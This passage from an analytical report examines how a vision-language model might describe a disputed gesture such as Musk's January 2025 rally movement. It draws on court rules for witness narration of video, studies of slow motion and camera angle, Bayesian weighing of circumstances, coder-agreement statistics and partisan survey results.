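New Jersey's approach is a compromise, and other courts allow either more narration or less. Rabner cites rulings from the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Mississippi and a federal court in Massachusetts that bar narration by anyone who was not present. These rulings start from the rule that an ordinary witness must have personal knowledge of the matter. In *Callaham* (2022), the District of Columbia's court rejected the argument that detectives could acquire such knowledge just by watching surveillance footage. In *Boyd* (2014), Kentucky's highest court let witnesses narrate only the parts of a recording that showed what they had perceived at the time.

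Rabner answered that the narrator has personal knowledge of the recording rather than of the events. Anyone who has studied a video carefully enough can testify to what is on it. This seems right, if incomplete, and it explains why the narrator can't go beyond what is on the video. Kentucky's own court later upheld a detective's narration of events he had not witnessed, so the strict rule may be less firm than it sounds.

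Courts that allow more tend to have had harder videos. In *Begay* (1994), a federal appeals court considered footage of more than 200 demonstrators in a violent confrontation with tribal police. An officer had watched it over 100 times and prepared a version with coloured circles and arrows to help jurors follow the defendants. The court thought that viewers would otherwise miss details with so much happening at once, and that making the jury spend as long on the tape as the officer had would waste everyone's time. (The officer had also slowed parts of it down. The judges in the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Fuquan K. Knight* compared basic playback tools to a magnifying glass.)

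In *Torralba-Mendia* (2015), the same appeals court approved narration by an officer who had watched each surveillance video about fifty times. He counted passengers, linked cars to members of a smuggling operation and used clothing to match people across clips. Under *Watson*, he would have had to leave that matching to the jury if the defence reasonably contested it. A California court added in *Son* (2020) that narration only has to be helpful, even if jurors could have found the details themselves by watching repeatedly.

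These courts have a better argument for letting a narrator point things out than for letting him draw conclusions. He can help jurors find the relevant moment in a crowded or hour-long video, but once he has, they can usually judge it as well as he can. Musk's gesture lasted seconds and was clearly recorded, with him at the centre of the frame, so by the reasoning of *Begay* it hardly needs a narrator.

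These limits rest on how judges read the rules of evidence and earlier cases. In *Watson*, Rabner cited psychological studies in the part on eyewitness identification, but none on whether narration changes what jurors see. Judges have argued for the limits carefully, but no benefit has been measured yet.

### How far a model resembles the narrator

Like the detective, a vision-language model was not at the event, knows it through a recording, and speaks to people who can look for themselves. It may also carry some unearned authority. But the model has less to go on when a user gives it a single still with no movement or sound, as often happens, whereas courts accepted narrators who had watched a video fifty or a hundred times.

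The ban on inferences from other evidence also matters more for a model. Vitelli knew which facts came from the video and which from the rest of his investigation, and a lawyer could ask him. A model's description may draw on a caption or remembered news coverage without any sign of it, as the experiments by Barua and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues suggest. In *Watson*, Vitelli had also told the jury that his department consulted another police agency before charging Watson, and the court ruled that an officer may not imply that he has incriminating "superior knowledge, outside the record". A model does much the same thing if it recognises the rally and press coverage influences its description of the arm. Its description should distinguish statements based on the image from those based on other sources.

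The comparison is weaker when it comes to what the listener needs. The detective can stop after describing the elbow because lawyers will argue about what it means and jurors will decide. Someone who asks a chatbot "Is this a Nazi salute?" may well want a verdict, and nobody else in the conversation can provide one. Applying the *Watson* limits to the model's whole answer would leave that question unanswered, so they should cover only the opening description. After that, the model can reason from the evidence, as lawyers do in their closing speeches, and make clear to the user that it has moved from description to argument.

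Courts also have safeguards for narration that a chat lacks. Rabner wanted judges to tell jurors that they, not the witness, decide what a video shows, and that they may reject the narration altogether. In the Caneiro case, the Superior Court of New Jersey ordered the prosecution to draft such an instruction. A model could supply a version of it by inviting the user to check a specific detail, which would do more good than a general notice that AI can make mistakes.

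Nobody cross-examines the model either, and a description that is entirely factual can still mislead through its choice of facts. Vitelli's account of the elbow was accurate, and Rabner noted that defence counsel could have balanced it by asking about the surfaces the robber touched with his bare hands. Users can ask follow-up questions, but they have to know what to ask about. A model therefore has to include, without being asked, the details that each side would want on the record. For Musk's gesture, those are at least the extended arm, the repetition, the hand on the chest and the words that followed.

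### The Musk video, described twice

Suppose a user supplies the full clip of Musk at the January 2025 rally, with sound, and names him. The user asks what he does with his right arm and what he says before and after. That question is focused enough to satisfy the limit on running commentary. This answer would pass the others:

> Musk thanks the crowd "for making it happen". He brings his right hand to his chest, then extends the arm outward and upward. He turns around and extends the arm again. Look at the angle of his palm while the arm is out. He then says, "My heart goes out to you."

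| Phrase | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Musk" | Passes | Nobody disputes who he is, and the user has named him. |
| "thanks the crowd 'for making it happen'" | Passes | The words are on the recording. |
| "brings his right hand to his chest" | Passes | It avoids both "slaps his chest" and "puts his hand to his heart", which lean in opposite directions. |
| "extends his right arm outward and upward" | Passes | It is true whether he was saluting or waving. |
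| "turns to face the other way and extends the arm again" | Passes | "Again" counts the movements without naming them. |
| "look at the angle of his palm" | Passes | Press accounts differ on the palm. The phrase directs attention to it without settling it, like the faint sounds in the Caneiro case. |
| "He then says, 'My heart goes out to you'" | Passes | It gives the words and their order without claiming that they explain the gesture. |

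This one would fail:

> Musk appears to slap his chest and give a Nazi salute, palm down. He repeats it so the people behind him can see it too, then says "My heart goes out to you" to cover himself. Given his politics, he knew how it would look.

| Phrase | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It appears that" | Fails | The movement is clear, so the phrase only makes a description sound like an opinion. |
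| "slaps his chest" | Doubtful | It describes force, which some viewers would contest. |
| "gives a Nazi salute" | Fails | It states an act label that is in reasonable dispute. |
| "palm down" | Fails, unless the footage settles it | Accounts differ, and one common definition of the salute turns on this detail. |
| "He repeats it" | Fails | "It" carries the disputed label into the next sentence. |
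| "so that the people behind him can see it too" | Fails | It supplies a purpose, as "to avoid leaving fingerprints" does. |
| "then says 'My heart goes out to you'" | Passes | The words are on the recording. |
| "to cover himself" | Fails | It supplies another purpose. |
| "Given his politics, he knew how it would look" | Fails | It infers a state of mind from evidence outside the video. |

A description that favours Musk can fail for the same reasons. "In a burst of enthusiasm, he awkwardly throws his heart to the crowd" includes a state of mind, an opinion and a purpose, but reports only one fact from the video, that he was facing a crowd. Because it sounds milder than the accusation, a model can more easily take a side this way without anyone noticing.

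If the user supplies only a photograph of the arm at full stretch, the model also has to cut most of the otherwise acceptable description. The photograph shows an extended right arm and perhaps a palm. The hand on the chest, the second movement and the words are evidence from outside the photograph, and a model that mentions them should say so.

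## Checking the recording and the circumstances before naming the act

A video of Musk's gesture shows more than a photograph, but somebody still chose its angle, speed, and where it starts and stops. Before a model names the act, it should find out what kind of recording it has and look for circumstances that bear on what the act meant.

People tend to trust video too readily. Scientific American's *Video evidence and eyewitness accounts* describes a 2008 experiment in which researchers falsely accused students of cheating at a computer gambling task and showed them a fake video of the cheating. Most of the students confessed without resistance. Genuine recordings can also mislead viewers, and psychologists have measured the effects of speed and camera position.

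### Slow motion and intent

A jury convicted John Lewis of fatally shooting a police officer in a Philadelphia doughnut shop in 2007. On appeal, his lawyer argued that repeated slow-motion replays had made a reflex look like a decision. The court rejected the argument, but Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse later found support for it in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016). According to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), the researchers showed people a video of a robbery that ended in a shooting, and those who watched it in slow motion were more likely to think the gunman had acted intentionally.

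The researchers then used the responses to simulate 1,000 juries of twelve. At normal speed, 39 juries would have begun deliberating with all twelve members ready to convict, compared with 150 in slow motion. The gap looks so large partly because all twelve jurors must agree. If jurors vote independently and each is ready to convict with probability p, a jury starts out unanimous for conviction with probability p¹². The results correspond to p of about 0.76 at normal speed and 0.85 in slow motion, so slow motion would have changed the mind of roughly one juror in eleven.

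Caruso and his colleagues think this happens because a slowed action seems to give the person more time to think. Reminding viewers how much time had really passed made the effect smaller but did not remove it.

In *Slow motion bias*, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2022) found a similar pattern with four clips of basketball fouls. Participants watched each foul at full, half and quarter speed and rated how intentional it was from 0 to 10. Quarter speed raised the ratings by 0.48 standard deviations in the planned sample of 40 people, and by 0.28 in the full sample of 102. Half speed made no measurable difference. Some participants also saw the playback speed on screen. In the full sample, they gave lower ratings overall, but slow motion raised their ratings just as much as everyone else's. Labelling a clip as "slowed four times" is therefore a poor substitute for watching it at normal speed.

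Normal speed may not give the right answer either. Hüttner and colleagues point out that nobody has an objective measure of what the players intended, so people may underestimate intent at full speed rather than overestimate it in slow motion.

Results for professional referees are mixed. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz et al., 2018) found that football referees chose more severe sanctions after slow-motion replays. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* (Mather and Breivik, 2020) found no consistent bias among 80 elite English officials who judged 60 incidents from foreign leagues. The officials called the contact deliberate 54 per cent of the time after two quarter-speed clips and 56 per cent after two at normal speed, a difference small enough to be chance. Slow motion instead sharpened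 their distinctions, making incidents that had earned a yellow card on the pitch look milder and those that had earned a red card look worse.

Expertise or the choice of clips may explain this. Mather and Breivik note that the original sports experiment had people recruited online judge only one tackle. In their own study every clip lasted six seconds, so the normal-speed versions also showed more of the build-up and aftermath. The safest reading is that slow motion sometimes makes an act look more deliberate to ordinary viewers.

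Football's protocol for video referees recommends slow motion for facts such as the point of contact, and normal speed for judging the intensity of an offence or deciding whether a handball is an offence. A model can likewise use a slowed clip to describe visible details, such as whether Musk's palm faced down, but it should rely on the normal-speed version when naming the act or making any claim about intent.

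That division also helps explain *State v. Knight*, a December 2024 decision in which the New Jersey Supreme Court approved slow-motion replay for a jury. Three men had robbed a man behind a deli. A camera inside the shop recorded about two seconds of four men passing a small, partly covered window in the back door. During deliberations the jurors asked to see the clip again, slowed down and with pauses, and the judge let them watch it that way in the courtroom. The Supreme Court held that the replay was "the same exact video" and that slowing it down did not distort it.

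The defendants had cited the 2016 study, and its three authors joined a brief to the court. The judges replied in a footnote that the concerns raised in the study would first need to pass the state's test for scientific evidence. They didn't have to go further, because the defendants disputed that they were the men in the video, and the clip wasn't needed to show what the robbers intended.

The court also endorsed a list of things for trial judges to consider before allowing such replays, including whether the video is hard to follow at normal speed, whether it could help to identify someone, and whether it bears on a dispute about intent. So the psychologists' objection could still succeed in a different case. The court's comparison with a magnifying glass also suits identity better than intent, because slow motion changes how long an act seems to last and enlarging a photograph doesn't.

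None of these experiments tested arm gestures or vision-language models, so they don't show that a model would misjudge a slowed clip of Musk. They are still relevant because the user, or the people who wrote the coverage the model learned from, may have formed an opinion from a slowed clip.

### Who is in the frame

Camera position can have a similar effect. A body camera on an officer's chest mostly films whoever is in front of the officer, while a dashboard camera often films the officer too. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera*, analysed 393 police videos from YouTube. The officer was visible 37 per cent of the time in the body-camera videos and 54 per cent in the dashboard ones.

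They then ran eight experiments, all with silent footage. In the first, 250 people watched either body-camera or dashboard-camera footage of three real incidents, two of them shootings. Those who saw the body-camera footage rated the officers' intent at 5.10 on average, against 5.61 for the dashboard footage, and recommended less punishment. Real incidents differ in many ways besides the camera, so the researchers also staged a scene in which one person bumps into another and filmed it with both cameras at once. Viewers of the body-camera footage still rated intent lower, at 2.66 against 3.25 with male actors and 2.79 against 3.58 with female actors, on a scale from 1 to 7. Across all eight experiments, the correlation between camera type and judged intent was 0.30, a moderate effect.

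This seems to happen because people attribute less intent to someone they can barely see. In one experiment, actors did obviously deliberate things, such as kicking over a bin. Viewers rated the intent at 4.97 when the body-camera clip hid the wearer's limbs. The rating rose to 6.46, about the same as for the dashboard view, when the wearer's arms or feet were visible. Adding the wearer's name and photograph instead made almost no difference. The researchers also tested whether viewers of body-camera footage sided with the officer because they shared the officer's point of view, and found no support for that.

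The effect on legal decisions was less consistent. In the last experiment, 203 people eligible for jury service in Illinois read a police report about a driver who crashed after an officer knocked on the car window. About 49 per cent of those who also watched the body-camera video would have charged the officer with assault, compared with 71 per cent of those who watched the dashboard video and 73 per cent of those who saw no video. Yet the people who only read the report gave the lowest ratings for intent. Turner and colleagues had not expected this result, which suggests that people consider much more than intent when deciding whether to bring charges.

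Other studies have had mixed results. The first study in *Look there!* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2019) was consistent with the body-camera effect. But in *What do you see?*, Korva, Bennell and colleagues (2022) found no direct effect of angle. They showed 330 Canadian students a staged arrest in which a man pulls away from an officer, falls, hits his head and has a seizure. The students saw it from the officer's chest, a bystander's position, a security camera or all three. Their existing views of the police influenced how they interpreted some of the angles, but not the body-camera one. An earlier experiment that Korva and colleagues describe suggests the opposite effect. Police candidates who watched a staged shooting through a body camera were more likely to say that the officer fired too early than those who watched surveillance footage.

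A model therefore can't correct for the camera by assuming that whoever is holding it acted more intentionally, by some fixed amount, than the video suggests, but it can tell the user who is out of frame. The video Jonathan Ross recorded on his phone mostly shows Renee Good and her car, and shows little of Ross. If Turner and colleagues are right, people who know the shooting only from that clip will tend to see less intent in what Ross did than people who watched a bystander's recording.

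### What a still removes from a movement

Stills like those of Obama and Harris that Musk's defenders posted are easy to find, because a large wave usually passes through a straight-armed position. If a politician waves for three seconds, a camera recording 30 frames a second captures 90 frames, and someone who wants an embarrassing picture needs only one of them.

A wave and a salute differ mostly in how the arm moves. In a wave, the arm bends and the hand moves from side to side. In a salute, the arm goes to one position and stops. A single frame shows the position but not whether the arm stopped there. A tight crop can also remove the person or crowd the speaker was greeting.

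The stills undercut any photograph of Musk offered as proof, but they are weak evidence that he was waving, because his critics rely on the video. A fair comparison would use his clip and the clips the stills came from. If a user uploads four photographs and asks why only one of these people is in trouble, a model should ask for the recordings or look for them before comparing the acts.

Having a video file may not solve the problem for a model. Developers commonly turn a video into still frames taken at intervals before the model receives it. At one frame a second, a two-second gesture becomes about two pictures, which may not show how the arm got there. A longer interval could miss the gesture altogether. A model that has only a few frames should treat them as photographs and say so. It should not tell the user that the arm "snapped out" or "swept across" if the frames don't show the movement.

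### What more cameras added in the Good shooting

Because several people filmed the killing of Renee Good, journalists could compare the same moment from more than one angle. In one distant, grainy clip, the car seems to hit Ross. In January 2026, The New York Times synchronised that clip with a closer one, which showed his feet away from the car and the car appearing to turn away from him as he opened fire. The Washington Post's frame-by-frame analysis found that the car moved towards Ross while he was in front of it, but that he got out of its way and fired at least two of his three shots from the side.

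These findings rule out some descriptions on both sides, such as "she ran him over" and "the car never moved towards him". Both are claims about what happened, so a model can correct them without taking a position on whether Ross was justified.

The extra angles left other questions open. Distance and blur make it hard to rule out slight contact between the car and Ross. The footage doesn't show whether Good was trying to get away or knew exactly where Ross was standing, or what Ross believed in the second or so before he fired. A claim of self-defence depends largely on that belief and on whether it was reasonable. More cameras can establish where the car and the officer were, but an investigator needs other evidence to work out what either person was thinking.

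Footage from a second camera sometimes changes how people judge an act. Korva and colleagues describe the case of Sammy Yatim, whom a Toronto police officer shot and killed. One video made the officer's actions appear justified, while another from a different angle suggested that they weren't. A court later convicted the officer of attempted murder. Korva and colleagues also report that in experiments by Jones, Crozier and Strange, people who saw both body-camera and surveillance footage judged the officer much as people who saw only the surveillance footage did. Warning viewers about the effect of camera position had not helped, so finding footage from another angle is more useful for a model than adding a caution about the footage it has.

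A model needs to check that two clips come from different cameras. Ten reposts of a video, some cropped and some slowed, are still one recording, so their agreement adds no evidence.

### The circumstances of Musk's gesture

Once the recording is as good as it is going to get, a model can turn to the circumstances. Many of them look damning or exculpatory until one asks whether they would have happened anyway. Let S be the claim that Musk meant people to recognise a Nazi salute, whether out of sympathy or as a provocation, and T the claim that he meant only to thank the crowd. By Bayes' rule, a circumstance C changes the odds like this:

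odds of S over T after C = odds before C × P(C given S) / P(C given T)

If C is equally likely under both claims, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however striking C is.

Repetition, for example, is strong evidence that Musk meant to make the movement but weak evidence of what he meant by it. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, responded to the ADL's "awkward gesture" statement by accusing it of defending a "Heil Hitler salute" that Musk had repeated "for emphasis and clarity". Doing it twice makes a random jerk of the arm unlikely. But Musk had turned to face the people behind him the second time, and a man thanking a crowd on all sides would do that too.

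The best evidence for the ADL's reading is that Musk put his hand on his chest and then said "My heart goes out to you." He could have thought of the words afterwards as an excuse, but the earlier hand movement fits them, so a cover story would have to have been planned. That is possible, and screen versions of the "Roman salute" also sometimes start at the chest, but the sequence is still more likely if Musk was thanking people.

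His critics' best evidence is the movement itself. People who send their hearts out to a crowd don't usually do it with a straight arm thrown up, and several people who have spent their careers studying or fighting Nazism recognised the form at once. In its statement, the ADL attributed the gesture to enthusiasm but didn't explain why enthusiasm would take that shape.

The audience is only limited evidence of what Musk meant. He was speaking to Trump supporters at a televised celebration, whereas a raised arm at a neo-Nazi meeting would have had an obvious meaning. As Jared Holt argued, a sincere salute in such a public setting would do serious harm to the speaker, but someone who enjoys provoking his opponents might want the publicity.

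Both sides can cite Musk's earlier conduct. In November 2023 he endorsed a post accusing Jewish communities of promoting hatred of white people, for which he later apologised. In December 2024 he wrote that only the AfD, a far-right party, could save Germany. But he had also visited Auschwitz in January 2024, and after the rally Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, defended him as a friend of Israel who was being smeared. Musk's record makes a deliberate provocation more plausible than it would be from a politician without one, but it is weak evidence, because very few supporters of far-right parties give Nazi salutes on television.

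Musk first mocked the accusation, writing that the "everyone is Hitler" attack was "sooo tired". Three days after the rally he posted a string of puns on the names of Nazi leaders, and the ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, told him that the Holocaust was not a joke. Two days later Musk told an AfD rally by video that Germany placed too much focus on past guilt. In February he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he was not a Nazi. The jokes and the denial are likely whether or not the accusation is true, because a man who thinks an accusation is ridiculous may well joke about it, and almost anyone would deny being a Nazi. The AfD speech is better evidence of his politics than of which gesture he made five days earlier, though his critics see both the puns and the speech as confirmation.

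The two strongest pieces of evidence are the form of the movement and the sequence from Musk's hand on his chest to his words, and they support opposite interpretations. A careful observer should give the other evidence less weight than most people have. On this evidence, a model has no good basis for claiming to know what Musk intended.

### Two gestures that officials investigated

Before the Army-Navy football game on 14 December 2019, some students from the two military academies made a circle with thumb and forefinger behind an ESPN presenter. The gesture can mean "OK", but white supremacists had also adopted it. Earlier that year the ADL had added it to its database of hate symbols, while warning that most people who use it don't mean it that way. It is also part of the "circle game", in which a player makes the shape where a friend will see it and punches the friend for looking.

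The academies investigated and announced on 20 December that the students had been playing the circle game and had no racist intent. Besides reviewing the footage, investigators had interviewed the people involved and obtained background checks. Both academies still criticised the students for being immature.

A model shown only the broadcast could not have reached this conclusion, because all three meanings use the same hand shape and the evidence that distinguished them came from the interviews and background checks. The model could have identified the shape, listed its possible meanings and noted that the innocent uses are far more common. It would have had to wait six days, until 20 December, to say more. After that, a model that searched for the event could report the finding and note that the institutions that made it were investigating their own students and had an interest in the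 answer.

The case of Jacob Hersant in Australia had the opposite outcome. On 27 October 2023, Hersant, a neo-Nazi, raised his arm and praised Hitler in front of news cameras outside the County Court in Melbourne, where he had just avoided prison for violent disorder. The state of Victoria had made the Nazi salute a crime six days earlier. His lawyers disputed that the gesture was a Nazi salute and argued that the ban infringed the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Magistrate Brett Sonnet convicted him in October 2024 and sentenced him to one month in prison that November. Hersant appealed.

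In Hersant's case, a recording with sound contained most of what mattered. He raised his arm and praised Hitler, and his words explained the gesture, just as Musk offered an explanation of his. Hersant's membership of a neo-Nazi group and the timing, days after the ban, made an innocent reading even harder. A model given the full clip could have used the label with confidence even before the magistrate did. A silent photograph would have shown only a man outside a building with his arm in the air, and the angle might have been no different from Musk's. The model would have had to ask who he was and what he was saying.

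A conviction is useful evidence, but a model should check what the court had to decide. Victoria's law also covers gestures that people could mistake for the salute, so a court can convict someone over a gesture that falls slightly short of the standard form. The constitutional argument concerns whether Victoria may punish the salute, so a win for Hersant on that point would not change what gesture he made.

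### What to check before using an act label

A model should do as many of these checks as it can itself, and ask the user only for the missing information most likely to change the answer. If nobody can supply it, the model should describe what is visible and say what is missing. Most of these checks are unnecessary when the act is clear and nobody has reason to dispute it.

- Is this the original recording? Look for signs of editing, cropping or AI generation, and for reversed lettering, since a mirrored image turns a left arm into a right one.
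- Is it a still, or a video from which the model has only a few frames? Ask for the seconds before and after the gesture.
- Is it running at normal speed? Use slow motion to check the position of a hand, then go back to normal speed before naming the act.
- Who is out of frame? Look for another camera that recorded the same instant.
- What did the person say, before as well as after? If there is no sound, look for a transcript.
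- Who is the person, and how does the model know? A name from the user or a caption may be wrong, and any argument from earlier conduct depends on it.
- Who was the gesture for, and what would it normally mean in that setting?
- What other acts look the same at this moment, and how common are they?
- Has a court or an official inquiry examined the event? Find the latest outcome, what evidence it considered and what definition it used.
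- Would each circumstance be just as likely if the other reading were true? If so, it shouldn't count towards the label.

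## Measuring how far people disagree, and along which lines

Two people can make all of these checks and still label Musk's gesture differently. Researchers can measure how often people disagree like this and whether party predicts which label they choose. Their evidence comes from surveys of the public and from coders, who label images or texts following written instructions.

### Correcting for lucky matches

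The simplest measure of inter-coder agreement is the share of items to which two coders give the same label. This share is misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. If only five photographs in a hundred show a salute, two coders who write "no salute" every time without looking will agree perfectly.

Statisticians correct for this by estimating how often the coders would match by chance. For two coders, a common measure is Cohen's kappa:

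κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of items on which the coders match. P_e is the share on which they would match if each used every label as often as before but ignored the pictures. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing labels. On a scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", it can count two ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than two that are far apart. Both measures equal 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

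*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two coders, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into two categories. In this report, the categories stand for "salute" (S) and "wave" (W).

| Clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meg | W | S | W | W | W | W | W | W | S | W |
| Owen | S | S | S | W | W | S | W | W | W | W |

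Meg and Owen match on six clips out of ten, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 0.4. They wrote "wave" 14 times and "salute" six times in total. Two labels drawn at random from those 20 would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, and kappa is 0.091. Their 60 per cent agreement is only slightly above the 56 per cent expected by chance, and they agree on only one salute.

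Researchers customarily accept an alpha of 0.80 or more and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.79, according to Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) in *K-Alpha Calculator*. Below 0.67, they treat the labels as unreliable. For kappa, many use a scale by Landis and Koch on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study, uses this scale while describing its categories as arbitrary. The statistician McHugh thought the scale too lenient for work where errors have serious consequences and proposed calling 0.60 to 0.79 only "moderate", according to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*.

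Alpha can also fall below zero, when coders disagree more often than they would by chance. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican label ten clips of politicians raising their arms, five from each party, and each coder labels the other party's gestures salutes and their own party's waves. They disagree on every clip, and alpha is −0.9. Two Democrats who label this way would agree on every clip and get an alpha of 1, so a high score means little unless the reader knows who the coders are.

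### How well coders agree about political pictures

Correcting for chance agreement can change how reliable a dataset's labels appear. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of hateful AI-generated images of human-like characters, two coders agreed on whether an image was hateful in 96.0 per cent of cases, but alpha was only 0.562, which counts as poor. The two figures imply that the rarer label made up about 5 per cent of all labels, so coders labelling at random in those proportions would have agreed about 91 per cent of the time.

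A third coder settled the remaining 4 per cent. Of the 141 disputed images that models had made from a written prompt alone, 74 were finally labelled hateful and 67 not hateful. Because the split was so even, the final label of a disputed image may depend on who the third coder was.

People can agree well on some labels for acts, such as protest. Scholz, Weidmann and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Computer Vision Interpretability*, had four coders decide whether 141,538 pictures from Twitter showed a protest, without seeing any accompanying text. Their instructions defined a protest as a public event at which at least one person present makes a political statement. Two coders labelled 65,120 of the images, and kappa was 0.81 for protest or no protest and 0.68 when they also had to match on whether they were certain.

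By the researchers' counts, coders in the protest study were unsure about a quarter of the images they labelled as protests and under 2 per cent of the rest. A few people standing in a square could be protesting or waiting for a bus, while an empty beach is clearly not a protest. Scholz and colleagues allowed for uncertainty because an image alone often lacks the context needed to interpret it, a problem that also applies to a still of a raised arm.

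Agreement tends to drop as questions move from what a picture contains to what it means. For *IRON-Meme* (2026), three students labelled about 1,400 social and political memes. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels the students shared by the number any of them used. It was 0.794 for the meme's viewpoint, 0.660 for the social groups in it and 0.532 for the role each group plays in the story. The researchers attribute the low figure for roles to subjective interpretation and unstated assumptions about groups. But the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance, and the students had 38 group labels to choose from, so part of the drop may come from having more ways to differ.

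*AHA-Memes* (2026) seems to break the pattern. Coders of 5,000 Arabic memes reached a kappa of 0.91 on whether a meme was hateful, a question that sounds highly subjective. They agreed less on the type of hate (0.75) and on whether harmless memes were humorous, sarcastic or something else (0.67). Agreement on hatefulness was probably high because, under the rulebook, a meme counted as hateful only if it attacked people over a protected characteristic such as religion or race, not if it was merely rude or insulting.

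Clear rules can produce agreement even about a loaded word. If a developer gave annotators the ADL's palm-down definition of a Nazi salute, they would probably agree about most clips in which the palm is visible. That would show that the definition is easy to apply, but it would not persuade people who think a salute also requires intent.

Without shared rules for judging images, agreement can be very low. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity and asked them how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were. Inter-rater reliability across all participants was 0.24. The researchers had deliberately favoured images that divided trained safety raters, so agreement would presumably have been higher on a random set.

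In the same study, the gaps between groups depended on whose reaction people were rating. When people rated how harmful an image was to them, a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. When they rated how harmful others would find it, the probability was 0.53. The gap between women and men also narrowed, from 0.55 to 0.52. Apparently, people from different groups differ less in how they expect others to react than in how they react themselves.

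### Recording who disagrees with whom

When coders disagree, most projects keep the majority's label and discard the rest. That makes sense if the minority misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button, but it loses information if the minority is mainly one kind of person.

Rastogi and colleagues tested for this by dividing agreement within a group by agreement between that group and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for the youngest adults as a whole, but about 1.4 for young Black adults. Broad categories can therefore hide a subgroup that sees images differently. The study did not sort people by political party.

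*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) focuses on differences by party. Across four surveys, 5,575 American adults gave about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images on a seven-point attitude scale. The topics included immigration, guns, abortion and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. About 65 people rated a typical image, which is enough to compare groups as well as calculate an overall average.

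Sirotkina then trained a classifier to predict, from the image alone, whether two groups would rate it similarly or one would rate it much higher. The score is the classifier's accuracy on whichever outcome is harder to predict, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The classifier scored 68.7 per cent for Democrats against Republicans and 78.9 per cent for liberals against conservatives, but only 50 to 58 per cent for age, gender, education and similar divisions. A version that also learned from the raters' characteristics scored 68.9 per cent for age and 62.0 per cent for gender.

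Part of the difference is that the party gap can be measured more reliably. Sirotkina split the raters at random into two halves and calculated each image's gap separately in each half. The two sets of gaps had a correlation of 0.74 for party, 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender. With these samples, most of the apparent difference between men and women on any one image is noise.

Sirotkina calls the approach "perspectivist", a term for methods that keep each group's answers instead of merging them into one label. The strong form of perspectivism holds that several valid answers coexist and that the correct one depends on the group. Sirotkina limits this to evaluations, such as whether a picture's tone is favourable, and accepts that factual questions have correct answers. The limit matters because the surveys asked about attitudes. A Democrat and a Republican can agree that a photograph shows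 soldiers at the border but feel differently about it. Their ratings don't show whether they would name a disputed act differently.

For *Protest Activity Detection and Perceived Violence Estimation from Social Media Images* (2017), Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo showed online workers pairs of protest photographs and asked which looked more violent. Ten workers judged each of 58,295 pairs, and a statistical model turned their choices into one violence score per image. Sirotkina later reanalysed the data and found that images with higher violence scores also tended to be those a classifier predicted Republicans would view more favourably, with a correlation of 0.42. She concluded that perceived violence is "not politically neutral".

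That claim goes further than the evidence. Fire and police appear in many of the high-scoring photographs, and Republicans may prefer pictures that show protesters unfavorably while agreeing with Democrats about how violent those pictures are. Nobody recorded the workers' politics, so, as Sirotkina acknowledges, the data can't show whether Republicans and Democrats would score the same image differently.

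More direct evidence comes from *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025), which analysed labels for American images and Dutch texts. Labels differed significantly with coders' gender and political identity on a range of tasks.

Simple counting produces much less division. Roush, Sood and Theodoridis (2023), in *Partisan Vision?*, asked people to count the badly parked cars in a photograph and varied whether the caption described a Democratic or a Republican meeting. Democrats counted 6.1 on average outside a Democratic meeting and 8.7 outside a Republican one, but the medians were 5 and 6. Republicans' averages hardly differed between the two captions. After watching a ten-second video, Democrats estimated that 5.4 people had worn masks and Republicans 5.9. Partisans seem to see roughly the same cars and masks. But counting is a mild test, and Dan Kahan's experiments with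 footage of more heated events found wider divisions.

### How Americans interpreted Musk's gesture

The best data on the gesture come from YouGov's *Elon Musk's Gesture* (2025), which surveyed 1,019 adult US citizens between 29 January and 1 February 2025. YouGov drew them from its opt-in panel and weighted their answers to match the population. It showed them a 15-second clip and asked which description best fitted their interpretation.

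| Answer after the clip | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Nazi salute | 37% | 65% | 39% | 8% |
| A gesture from his heart | 42% | 18% | 33% | 76% |
| A Roman salute | 5% | 1% | 7% | 4% |
| A wave | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| A random movement or spasm | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Something else | 3% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Not sure | 9% | 8% | 9% | 8% |

Alpha is no use for a single clip like this one. With only one item, the same answers supply both the observed and the expected disagreement, so the two are equal and alpha is always zero unless everyone agrees. A better measure is the chance that two people picked at random give the same answer. If p_i is the share of one group choosing answer i and q_i is the share of the other, then

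P(same answer) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₇q₇

For two Democrats this is 0.65² + 0.18² plus some small terms, or about 0.46. The other pairings work out as follows.

| Pair | Chance of the same answer |
|---|---|
| Two Republicans | 0.59 |
| Two Democrats | 0.46 |
| Two people from the whole sample | 0.33 |
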